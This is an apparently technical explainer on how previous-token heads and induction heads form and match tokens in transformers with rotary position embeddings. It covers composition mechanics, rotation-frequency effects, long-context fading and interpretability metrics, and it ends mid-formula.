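# Previous-Token Heads and Induction Heads in Transformers with Rotary Position Embeddings

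## Induction heads and the ways a transformer encodes position

An induction head is an attention head, one of many small units in a transformer language model, that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If an article introduces a chemist named Ilse Varga and later repeats "Ilse", the head attends to the word that followed "Ilse" the first time and raises the probability of "Varga", even if no such person appears in the training data. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how these heads operate in two-layer models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models and argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as its context grows. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational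 for large ones.

The induction mechanism depends on position because the model has to identify which token (a word or piece of a word) comes directly before each token. Transformers encode position in several ways. Most current open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates certain vectors by an angle proportional to position, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position at the input.

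### Inside an attention head

A transformer converts each token into a vector, the token embedding. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. The heads of an attention layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

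A head multiplies the residual stream x at each position by three learned matrices to get a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between the current position m and a position n is the dot product of the query at m and the key at n, up to a constant scale. The causal mask removes every position after m, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the residual stream at m.

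Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two parts. The QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built from W_V and W_O, determines what it copies from there. A position-encoding scheme can therefore affect the QK circuit without changing the OV circuit.

### The circuit on "a b c a b"

If the sequence "a b c a b", with positions 1 to 5, continues its pattern, the next token is c. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict it.

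The previous-token head acts first, attending one position back from every position and writing information from there into the current position. At position 3, where the token is c, it attends to the b at position 2, and its OV circuit writes a transformed copy of b into a part of the residual stream that does not hold the current token. Position 3 now carries both c and a tag that amounts to "preceded by b". Positions 2 and 5 carry "preceded by a", and position 4 carries "preceded by c".

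The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, b, and its keys from the tags. Only the key at position 3 matches, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit reads c from that position and raises the probability of c. The identity of c affects only this copying step, not the match.

In this arrangement, called K-composition, a later head uses an earlier head's output to form its keys. In Q-composition, it uses that output to form its queries. Both need heads in at least two layers, so one-layer models have no induction heads of this kind.

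Elhage and colleagues found K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, but a software bug distorted their published diagram of composition strengths, so an outside check is useful. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported the same structure in other two-layer models without MLP layers. He used ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see how the model's performance changes. Replacing the previous-token head's scores with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause, so the head in those models did almost exactly what the trace describes. A similar idealization of the induction head recovered only about 65%, plus another 10% once it also matched on the last two tokens together, which suggests that the induction head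 did rather more than the trace describes.

For larger models, where reading the weights is much harder, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). The prefix-matching score is the head's mean attention to that following token. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't help the head. But a high score does not establish K-composition, because the head could attend to the right token through another mechanism.

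### Learned position vectors, and what GPT-2 does with them

GPT-2 adds a different trained vector for each position to the token embedding before the first layer. If x is the content and p the position vector, a head computes its query, key and value from x + p. Every later layer can read the position vector from the residual stream, and an OV circuit can copy it to another token.

The 1,024 position vectors in GPT-2 small, the version with 12 layers of 12 heads, lie along a helix. Averaging them in groups of ten, so that ten neighboring positions share one vector, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged, and its sharpest previous-token head, in layer 4, keeps almost the same attention pattern. The model therefore seems to use a less direct method than having a head at position 40 look up the vector for position 39.

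The finer information appears to come from early heads that spread their attention roughly evenly over the preceding tokens. Their outputs add a smoother, revised position signal to the residual stream. Previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3 use this signal to score later positions above earlier ones nearby. They also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. Because the causal mask blocks future tokens, the previous token is left with the highest score. This mechanism works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then lowers the previous token's score too.

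The layer-4 head combines these rough signals into a sharp one. It gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as its second most favored offset (the number of tokens back). Stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts this head, even with the original position vectors intact. The head also helps the model copy text. In a prompt that asks GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". Redirecting the head's attention so that "pirate" receives the tag for "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the most likely next word at 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction changes little, probably because the earlier heads still supply the correct tag.

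So even with explicit position vectors, GPT-2 relies heavily on the causal mask and on content matching. A rotary model has both too.

### Position without a vector in the residual stream

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, wanted to reuse stored token representations from one stretch of text in the next. If the residual stream contained position vectors, the stored representations would carry the wrong positions. They therefore added the vectors at every layer, but only to the inputs of the queries and keys. The values receive no position vectors, so the layer's output contains no explicit position information.

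A score bias adds a number to each attention score according to the offset, without changing any vectors. The T5 model learns these numbers. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, which uses a fixed penalty that grows linearly with the offset. NoPE is attention with no explicit position encoding, so only the causal mask distinguishes one order of the preceding tokens from another.

RoPE acts on the queries and keys themselves. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, began from a requirement: the score should depend on the two tokens' content and on the offset, and on nothing else about position. For a query or key with just two coordinates, x and y, a rotation meets it. At position m the model replaces the pair with

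x′ = x cos(mθ) − y sin(mθ),  y′ = x sin(mθ) + y cos(mθ),

where θ is a fixed angle per token. To see why the absolute position drops out, picture the query as an arrow of length |q| at angle α and the key as an arrow of length |k| at angle β. Rotation moves them to α + mθ and β + nθ. Their dot product is

|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ),

and m and n enter only through the offset m − n. Put a thousand tokens in front of "a b c a b" and, for the same query and key content, the score between the final b and the c stays the same.

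A real head has many coordinates. RoPE divides them into rotary pairs, two coordinates that turn together at one speed, and the score is the sum over pairs. Writing R(m) for all the rotations at position m, the identity becomes

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k.

With d rotated coordinates, pair i turns by

θᵢ = B^(−2(i−1)/d) radians per token, for i = 1, …, d/2.

The constant B is the base, which Su and colleagues set at 10,000. In a head with 128 rotated coordinates, the fastest pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens. Raising the base to 500,000 doesn't change the fastest pair, but the slowest then takes roughly 2.6 million tokens. A head can therefore use fast pairs to separate neighboring positions sharply and slow pairs to compare content in nearly the same way across long distances.

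Su and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the score that tends to shrink as the offset grows. The bound only limits the score, so a head whose queries and keys suit a distant offset can still give that offset a high score.

The equations in *Translution* (2025) show that RoPE does not rotate the values. Like the method of Press and colleagues, RoPE gives the OV circuit no position vector to copy.

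### Which models use which scheme

RoPE spread partly because it performed well. In EleutherAI's 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings*, models of about 1.4 billion parameters reached a validation loss of 2.173 with RoPE, 2.223 with T5's bias and 2.240 with learned absolute vectors. ZeroEntropy's glossary entry *RoPE (Rotary Positional Embedding)* lists Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the model families that use RoPE.

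Many models rotate only part of each head, which is called partial RoPE. The model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) rotates the first 25% of the coordinates. The *Pythia* (2023) models, which are used in much interpretability work, rotate the same share. A Pythia model with 256 coordinates per head, the size in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), thus has 32 rotary pairs and 192 unrotated coordinates. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score in such a head as a sum over the rotary pairs plus a sum over the remaining coordinates. The second sum matches content in the same way at every offset, which could make induction easier.

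Newer designs mix the options by layer. In Gemma 4, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), the sliding-window layers, which see only recent text, rotate every coordinate with base 10,000. The full-attention layers use base 1,000,000 and rotate only the first 25% of pairs, the fastest under the frequency formula. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that Qwen3-Next also rotates a quarter of each head, and adopts the same share. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports that Llama 4 drew on a design that alternates RoPE layers with NoPE layers. A result about "RoPE models" may therefore hold for only some of these models.

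| Scheme | Where position enters | Position vector in the residual stream? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embedding | Token embedding, once | Yes | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Vectors for queries and keys only | Inputs to W_Q and W_K, every layer | No | Shortformer, Anthropic's small models |
| Score bias | Attention score | No | T5, ALiBi |
| RoPE, full or partial | Rotation of queries and keys | No | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia |
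| NoPE | Nowhere; causal mask only | No | Some layers in mixed designs |

### The models in which K-composition first appeared

The induction circuit was discovered in models that encode position more like RoPE than like GPT-2, so RoPE did not take away something the circuit needed. Elhage and colleagues, following Press and colleagues, added fixed sinusoidal vectors immediately before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K and added nothing to the values. Olsson and colleagues used a similar mechanism in their small models and write that the models they study "do not add positional information into the residual stream". Position therefore entered only the queries and keys, a property that Elhage and colleagues note rotary attention shares.

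K-composition therefore does not need position vectors in the residual stream, but a pointer-style induction head, which is based on Q-composition, does. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this kind of head in GPT-2. However, *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, notes that a model might rederive position by other means and use that instead, though the walkthrough's author knew of no case.

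The position encoding in the Anthropic models only partly resembles RoPE. When a model adds position vectors to the inputs of queries and keys, the score includes a product of the two position vectors that doesn't depend on the tokens. Shifting a sinusoidal vector by one position rotates it, so the weights can learn to make that product largest one token back. RoPE adds no such term. It only rotates queries and keys that the head has already computed from the residual stream, and if their angles varied freely from token to token, the favored offset would vary too. Elhage and colleagues call the rotary case "straightforward" in a footnote, without elaborating.

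We therefore need to explain how a rotary head attends to the previous token regardless of content, and what it writes, which may be only the identity of the preceding token or may also include some trace of position. The induction head then applies its own rotation to its queries and keys when it reads this output. A key built from the tag "preceded by b" may match the query well at an offset of 2, but at an offset of 2,000 the fast-rotating dimension pairs have turned hundreds of times and may point in any direction. K-composition works under RoPE only if enough of the match remains after rotation.

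## How rotation alone can make a head attend to the previous token

A rotary score depends on the content of the query and key and on the offset between them, so a head that always attends to the previous token has to keep content from affecting the score. If W_Q produces the same query at every position and W_K produces the same key, only the offset can change the score. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional on an input if shuffling the keys among the earlier positions leaves the score at each position unchanged. They point out that identical keys make any rotary head positional. Without rotation, identical keys give every position the same score, so attention is uniform.

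Tokens differ from position to position, so the queries and keys can be identical across positions only if the residual stream has a constant direction, a component that is nearly the same at every position. W_Q and W_K read this component and ignore the rest. Suppose for now that the model has such a component.

### The score as a sum of cosines

In rotary pair i, let the query be an arrow at angle αᵢ and the key an arrow at angle βᵢ, the same at every position before rotation. Write Aᵢ for the product of their lengths and φᵢ for αᵢ − βᵢ. The score at offset r is then

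s(r) = Σᵢ Aᵢ cos(rθᵢ + φᵢ).

Each pair contributes a cosine wave in the offset, with amplitude Aᵢ and phase φᵢ. The base and the head size fix the speeds θᵢ, while training can set the amplitudes and phases through W_Q and W_K.

To favor the previous token, the head sets φᵢ = −θᵢ in every pair, which gives the key a head start of one token's rotation. By position m − 1, RoPE has turned the key by (m − 1)θᵢ, and the head start brings the total to mθᵢ. RoPE turns the query at position m by mθᵢ too, so the two arrows line up in every pair, whatever m is. The score becomes

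s(r) = Σᵢ Aᵢ cos((r − 1)θᵢ),

and every cosine equals 1 at offset 1.

### A head of size 64

With head size 64 and base 10,000, there are 32 pairs, with speeds from 1 radian per token down to about 0.00013. If every amplitude is 1, the scores are:

| Offset | 8 fastest pairs | 12 slowest pairs | All 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 6.93 | 11.99999 | 30.92 |
| 1 (previous token) | 8.00 | 12.00000 | 32.00 |
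| 2 | 6.93 | 11.99999 | 30.92 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 11.99995 | 28.30 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 11.99990 | 25.59 |

Nearly all of the separation comes from the fast pairs. For a small angle, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so a pair that turns ten times more slowly separates neighboring offsets about a hundred times less. The fastest pair alone provides 0.46 of the 1.08 gap between the previous token and its neighbors. The 12 slowest pairs together provide about 0.00001. They do no harm here, because they add almost exactly 12 to every nearby score, and adding the same constant to all scores does not change the softmax.

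With unit amplitudes, the gap of about 1.08 gives the previous token only about three times the weight of either neighbor, because the ratio between two attention weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. At the end of a 20-token sequence, the previous token gets about 59% of the attention. Multiplying every amplitude by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 and raises that share above 99.99%. The eight fast pairs could reach a ratio of about 200 to 1 with amplitudes of 5, while the 12 slowest pairs would need amplitudes of nearly half a million. Most models divide scores by the square root of the head size, here 8, before computing attention weights, so they need amplitudes eight times as large in each case.

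Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, built this head by hand, with a residual stream of 768 coordinates and a sequence of 20 tokens. He fixed one coordinate of the stream at 1. W_K maps this coordinate to the key (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and W_Q maps it to the same vector rotated back by one position and multiplied by a scale factor. Attention sharpened as he raised the factor from 1 to 10 to 100. He remarks that real previous-token heads usually look like the version with factor 100.

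Fast pairs are also less affected when the queries and keys still vary somewhat with content. If that variation shifts a pair's phase by half a radian, the pair's peak moves by 0.5/θᵢ tokens, which is half a token for the fastest pair but almost four tokens for the eighth fastest.

### What one head can do with and without rotation

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that for any nonzero query and any offset r, some key makes attention largest at exactly that offset. Their proof uses the same construction but gives the key a head start of r tokens instead of one, so that all the cosines equal 1 at offset r. No other offset ties with r because the rotation speeds are algebraic numbers and π is not, so a pair never returns to exactly its starting angle after a whole number of tokens.

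They set a stricter standard for the previous-token pattern. For any maximum length N and any tolerance ε > 0, some choice of weights must put more than 1 − ε of the attention on the previous token. A NoPE head fails this test on a three-token sequence made of a start token followed by the same word twice. At the third position, both copies of the word have the same key, so they get the same score. The start token also gets some attention, which leaves less than half for each copy. The same example shows that a NoPE head can't produce a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself.

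This impossibility result concerns a head in isolation. In a deeper layer, the two copies may no longer have the same residual stream, because earlier heads have averaged over different contexts. GPT-2's early heads use the causal mask in a similar way, and *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) states that a three-layer transformer without position encoding can implement the whole induction mechanism. RoPE lets a single head in the first layer do the previous-token step, and Barbero and colleagues found such a head in Gemma 7B.

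Their proof that RoPE meets the standard needs only one rotary pair. With identical queries and keys of squared length A and a one-token head start, the attention to the previous token is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(A(cos((r − 1)θ) − 1))),

where the sum runs over every other available offset r. Each exponent is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero as A grows. The argument fixes the maximum length first and only then chooses A, and with a single pair the necessary A can be enormous. At 1 radian per token, 44 tokens make almost exactly seven full turns, so offset 45 scores 0.99984 against 1 for the previous token. At offset 711 the difference is about two billionths. To give the previous token 100 times the weight of that distant one, A would have to be in the billions.

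Using several speeds avoids most of these near-ties. At offset 45, the eight fast pairs of the worked example reach a total of only about 3.5, against 8 at offset 1, because most of them are out of alignment when the fastest pair lines up again. Urrutia and colleagues study a related task, where the last token specifies a position and the model must output the symbol there. They prove that one rotary pair is enough for any given length n, but if it turns by more than 2π/n per token, it no longer singles out one position. Over a long sequence, a pair slow enough to avoid these repeats separates neighbors poorly.

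### Why attention need not fade with distance

Su and colleagues justified their choice of rotation speeds partly on the grounds that the upper bound on the attention score shrinks as tokens get farther apart. Many later authors thought RoPE was useful because attention decays with distance, and *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists average decay among RoPE's basic properties.

In the cosine sum, this kind of decay corresponds to setting every phase to zero. The query and key then point the same way in each pair before rotation, so the score is highest at offset 0, and they fall out of alignment in more pairs as the offset grows. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives the rate of decay for queries and keys whose positive alignment is spread about evenly over the pairs. Their expected attention falls roughly with the logarithm of the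 distance, because the rotation speeds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

Barbero and colleagues object that real queries and keys need not be aligned before rotation. If they are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected score is zero at every offset, because rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution and the expected dot product of two independent vectors with mean zero is zero. In their simulations, scores fell with distance when every entry of every query and key was 1, but not when the entries were Gaussian. They also drew one Gaussian query and one Gaussian key and repeated them at every position. Scores still showed no clear decay, so constant vectors must also be aligned to produce it.

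Other analyses fit this account. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that the favored position depends on the amplitudes and phases of the pairs as well as on distance, and *ID-Align* (2025) points out that the original bound is not tight. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) makes the best case for decay, deriving a distance-based decay for heads that use only slowly rotating dimensions. Even in that analysis, the causal mask counteracts the decay over several layers by increasing the influence of early tokens.

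Decay alone cannot produce a previous-token head, because a score that falls steadily from offset 0 always ranks the current token above the previous one. The previous-token head is local, and its scores in the table do fall beyond offset 1, but it needs nonzero phases to peak at that offset. Other nonzero phases can place a head's peak 500 tokens back. RoPE produces decay only for some settings of the phases, so decay can't be the main explanation of what RoPE offers a model.

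### Whether training finds the right phases

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. Urrutia and colleagues trained a one-head model with a single rotary pair on the position-lookup task. Its keys converged to a single direction, and the angles of its queries came to encode the requested position, as in their theoretical solution. The model was tiny and the task depended only on position, so there was little pressure for the keys to differ in direction.

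In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a convergence theorem for a model that must learn both layers of an induction circuit. Each prompt alternates inputs and labels, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and ends with a question input. Each label is a linear function of its input, and the function changes from prompt to prompt. Because the inputs come from a set of K fixed orthogonal vectors, the model can answer by finding an earlier copy of the question input and copying its label. To do that, it must first connect each label with the input just before it.

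The theorem assumes that the token embeddings lie on a cone, meaning that they all make about the same angle with a common axis. In the proof, every embedding contains the same unit vector, with the content in separate coordinates. This gives the first layer its constant direction from the start. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the speeds, for prompts of N tokens:

- The pairs that rotate the content turn by at most about 1/N² radians per token, so they hardly move over the whole prompt.
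- The cosines of the pairs that rotate the shared vector add up to nearly a pulse, with one high value at distance zero and almost the same lower value at every other distance up to N. The permitted error is of order 1/N.

The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Only parts of the two query matrices are trainable. The shared vector produces a fixed first-layer key, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), the same key Wendler chose by hand. Gradient descent trains the first layer while the second stays fixed, and then trains the second. The theorem also requires N to be much larger than both K and the embedding size.

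Under these conditions, the first layer learns to put at least 1 − ε₁ of its attention on the previous token, where ε₁ shrinks like 1/√N. With a fixed learning rate and pulse height, this takes at most on the order of KN log N steps. The second layer then learns to match the question input, and the loss converges. Cheng and colleagues add that, by the same reasoning, if the labels stood any other fixed distance after their inputs, training would produce a head that attends that far back.

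The pulse assumption is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary RoPE. In the worked example, the sum over the fast pairs falls from 8 at the peak to 6.93, 4.35 and 1.69 at successive steps away from it. This decline is too gradual for a constant error of order 1/N to cover when N is large. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sum for the most active pairs in three open models and judged the shape consistent with their condition, but the match is loose if the inequality is taken literally. The sum still peaks in the right place, so the theorem may well hold under weaker conditions. Since the model is given its constant direction and its first-layer key, the theorem establishes only that gradient descent can find the matching phases in the query.

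### Sharing one rule across positions

A scheme based on offsets also helps in training, because the head learns the same rule from every position. Wang and Sato compared absolute and relative encodings in a two-layer transformer, treating each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of learned links between pairs of vectors. Within each of their sequences, a given trigger token is always followed by the same output token.

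With absolute vectors, the first layer has to learn a separate link from each position t to position t − 1. An earlier theorem by Bietti and colleagues, which Wang and Sato restate, shows that after one gradient step for each matrix, the strength of these links falls at least as fast as 1/t, so links late in the sequence are weak. With the relative encoding, the link connects a token to the vector for "one back", and its strength doesn't depend on the token's position. In Wang and Sato's experiment on sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model stored over 90% of the desired links. The absolute model failed on most positions after 128, even though it had trained on the full length.

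However, their relative encoding adds a vector for each offset to the keys instead of rotating queries and keys as RoPE does, so neither the theorem nor the experiment tests a rotary model. The argument about sharing should still apply, since a rotary score also depends on position only through the offset, but the equations do not. In Wang and Sato's relative model, each token in the vocabulary has to learn its own link to the "one back" vector, and they note that the mechanism does not activate for tokens outside the training distribution. The rotary construction has an advantage here, because a head that reads a constant direction uses the same query for every token that has that component, including unfamiliar ones.

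Even if the previous token's score stays a constant amount above the others, its share of attention shrinks as the sequence grows. If the previous token scores 1 and all other tokens score 0, its share at position t is e/(t + e − 1), which is about 23% at position 10 and 1% at position 256. To keep the share steady, the head needs a score gap that grows with the logarithm of the length. For this reason, Wang and Sato analyze a second version of their model with larger weights, and the rotary head needs larger amplitudes.

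### Long contexts and content that varies

All of these constructions rely on queries and keys that are constant or nearly so. The proofs don't show how much the queries and keys can vary before a head stops attending to the previous token over thousands of tokens, or whether a model would use a head for position alone.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, study what happens when one head must distinguish both positions and content. They measure positional sensitivity as the change in score when a key moves by one token, divided by the overall size of the pairs' contributions. Most of this sensitivity comes from the fast pairs, but over a long range of offsets the sum of the fast pairs' contributions behaves much like random noise with mean zero. At some offsets, this noise can change which of two keys a query scores higher.

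Wu and colleagues derive a limit on context length from this tension. For a fixed comparison between two keys, the head must fail beyond some length. Either the preference reverses at more than a tolerated share of offsets, or a one-token move changes the score too little to detect. The result holds under conditions on the tolerances and on how Wu and colleagues calibrate their bounds.

The limit doesn't rule out a purely positional head, because its keys are all alike and it doesn't have to favor one over another by content. The limit matters for a previous-token head whose keys still carry some content, and more directly for the induction head, which has to select one key by its content however far back the earlier occurrence is.

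## How an induction head matches tokens when queries and keys are rotated

The induction head has to compare the current token with a tag that another head wrote at an earlier position, and RoPE rotates the query and the key by different amounts. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work on induction circuits left out RoPE.

### The score with the tag inside the key

Let e(t) be the embedding of token t. W_V and W_O belong to the previous-token head, and W_Q and W_K to the induction head. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, it adds W_O W_V e(tₙ₋₁) to the residual stream at position n. The induction head's key there, before rotation, is

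W_K [e(tₙ) + W_O W_V e(tₙ₋₁) + …],

where the dots stand for whatever other components have written. The part of the score that links the current token, at position m, to the tag is then

e(tₘ)ᵀ W_Qᵀ R(n − m) W_K W_O W_V e(tₙ₋₁).

In "a b c a b", m is 5 and n is 3. The product has the token b at both ends and the rotation R(−2) between them.

The tag does not depend on distance, because RoPE does not rotate values and the rotation in the previous-token head affects only where that head attends. But the earlier occurrence may be 2 or 2,000 tokens back, and the induction head must match the tag with the same W_Q and W_K in both cases.

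The term is again a sum of cosines over pairs, Σ Aᵢ cos(rθᵢ + φᵢ), but the amplitudes and phases now depend on the two tokens. In the simplest design, a matching tag gives a key parallel to the query in every pair the head uses, so each φᵢ is zero and a pair contributes Aᵢ cos(rθᵢ) at offset r. The pair contributes nothing when rθᵢ is a quarter turn, and it lowers the correct token's score when rθᵢ is half a turn.

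K-composition therefore remains possible under RoPE, but the match weakens with distance unless it uses slow pairs or unrotated coordinates. Slow pairs cannot separate neighboring positions, which a previous-token head must do. An induction head does not need them to, because the tags already distinguish the neighbors. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), which rebuilds an induction circuit by hand, describes slow pairs over short distances as "a position-free dot product".

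The match can involve more than token identity. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) splits attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into interactions between features, which are interpretable directions in the residual stream. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary". A "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side, which is the K-composition described by the equation. A feature for names of aunts and uncles also interacts with itself. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", removing that name feature from the keys of the relevant heads stopped the model from repeating "Sally". The analysis sets positional effects aside, so it shows K-composition in a production model but not how well the match holds as the distance between tokens grows.

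### How quickly the match fades

The table shows how much of the match score remains at each offset for three heads. One has size 64 and base 10,000, and matches tokens in its 12 slowest pairs of dimensions, with equal amplitudes. These pairs rotate at about 0.0032 to 0.00013 radians per token.

| Offset | 12 slowest pairs, base 10,000 | 12 slowest pairs, base 500,000 | All 64 coordinates, only 16 rotated |
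|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 99.4% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 64% | 71% |

At a distance of 100 tokens, the fastest of the twelve pairs has turned only 18 degrees. At 1,000 tokens, it has turned 180 degrees and the next two have turned more than 90, so three of the twelve pairs lower the correct token's score.

The softmax magnifies this loss. Suppose a perfect match scores 10 and 1,000 other tokens all score 0. At full strength, the matching token gets about 96% of the attention. At 44% strength, its score is about 4.4 and its share drops to 7%. The head could restore the share by making its queries or keys more than twice as long. It could also use only the six slowest-rotating pairs, which keeps 94% of the match at 1,000 tokens but leaves 12 coordinates instead of 24 for distinguishing all the tokens in the vocabulary. Training could also set the phases so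 that the pairs line up at offset 500, which leaves 79% of the match at both ends of the range from 0 to 1,000.

A match score that falls somewhat with distance may help. If "b" has occurred twice before, followed by a different token each time, the nearer occurrence gets the higher score, and recent text often predicts the next token better.

The prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues can miss this weakening with distance. If the repeated block is 50 tokens long, the match lies at offset 49, where the base-10,000 head still has 99.8% of its strength. A high score on such a block is weak evidence that the head can match an occurrence 1,000 tokens back.

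Raising the base to 500,000 slows the fastest of the twelve pairs to about 0.00027 radians per token, so half a turn takes roughly 11,500 tokens. Most of the fading then happens at distances at least ten times longer.

With partial RoPE, a Pythia head with 64 coordinates rotates 16 of them and leaves 48 unrotated. A match confined to those 48 keeps its full strength at every distance. If the head instead spreads the match evenly over all 64 coordinates, as in the last column, the unrotated ones always supply 75% of the original strength and the rotated ones add or subtract at most 25%, so the match keeps at least half its strength. Pythia is therefore an easy case for K-composition, and evidence from Llama or Mistral, which rotate every coordinate, is a stronger test of the mechanism.

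The convergence theorem of Cheng and colleagues shows that gradient descent can learn the matching step when rotation hardly disturbs it. The theorem requires the pairs that carry content to rotate by no more than about 1/N² radians per token for an N-token prompt, or a millionth of a radian when N is 1,000. The slowest pair in the base-10,000 head rotates over a hundred times faster, so the theorem does not settle the harder case of faster rotation.

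### The pointer route in GPT-2

Learned position vectors allow a second kind of induction circuit, in which the first head passes on a position instead of a token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which are as follows for the sequence "a b c a b".

1. At position 5, a duplicate-token head uses b as its query and finds the earlier b at position 2.
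2. Its OV circuit copies the position vector p₂ into the residual stream at position 5, which now holds a pointer to position 2.
3. The induction head forms its query from this pointer. Its weights shift the pointer one token forward, so that the query matches a key made from p₃.
4. The head attends to position 3 and copies c.

This is Q-composition. *Induction heads—illustrated* suggests that Q-composition induction heads form less easily than K-composition ones, since the model has to move position information between tokens and do arithmetic on it.

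RoPE breaks the route at step 2, because the duplicate-token head has no p₂ to copy. The head also cannot pass on the distance it looked back, because the offset affects only the attention weights, not the values.

A rotary model might instead compute its own position signal, for example from the causal mask, and copy that. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, the first token gets a share of 1/n at position n, and if that token is distinctive, the head's output reveals n. But a pointer has to be accurate to a single token, and the share changes by only about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 and by about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. A signal this coarse might be enough for the model to detect that it is late in the text, but not to find the token after "b". The induction head would also rotate the pointer and the keys before comparing them, so this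 match would weaken with distance too.

A rotary model might still be able to build a pointer circuit, since several heads and MLP layers could sharpen the position signal. To show that a model does this, an experimenter would have to find a position signal in the residual stream, show that a duplicate-token head copies it, and show that changing the copy moves the induction head's attention.

### Why composition scores are ambiguous

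Researchers often look for K-composition in the weights, without running the model. The usual composition score multiplies the matrices on the path between two heads and divides by their separate sizes:

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖ / (‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖ ‖W_O W_V‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means the later head's keys depend strongly on the directions in which the earlier head writes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) derives the score from attention without rotation and examines it on GPT-2 small, whose heads use the same W_Qᵀ W_K at every distance.

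In a fully rotary head, the correct matrix for comparing a query and key at offset r is W_Qᵀ R(−r) W_K. This equals W_Qᵀ W_K at offset 0, but an induction head needs to attend at offset 0 only when the current token repeats the one just before it. Because the matrix differs for every r, one number cannot describe the composition at all distances.

Even with the rotation included, the norm of W_Qᵀ R(−r) W_K W_O W_V can miss a failed match, because it measures size and ignores sign. If the rows of W_Q are perpendicular and equally long, the norm is the same at every offset, even one where each pair of dimensions in use has rotated half a turn and the correct token scores lowest. A more informative test would compute the composed score for many tokens at several offsets and check whether each token scores highest with its own tag.

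The ordinary score, which ignores rotation, can still find the right head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) reports that the score ranks the known previous-token head first for the induction heads tested in Pythia-410m. However, that model rotates only a quarter of the query and key coordinates, so ignoring rotation affects the score less than it could in a fully rotated model.

Circuit-tracing methods face the same difficulty. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), ACC used a separate QK matrix for each position, while its successor, ACC++, needs only one per head. A companion note, *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, says that ACC++ transforms each token's residual-stream vector according to its position, so that multiplying by the fixed matrix gives the same score as RoPE. The transformation requires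 approximately inverting W_Q and W_K, which is numerically safe only if neither matrix shrinks some directions enormously more than others. The note reports that this holds in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Because the token vectors now carry the position information, a composition score that uses the fixed matrix without them still describes offset 0.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns the dependence on offset into a measurement. For each head, he averages

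‖W_Qᵀ [R(Δ) − I] W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

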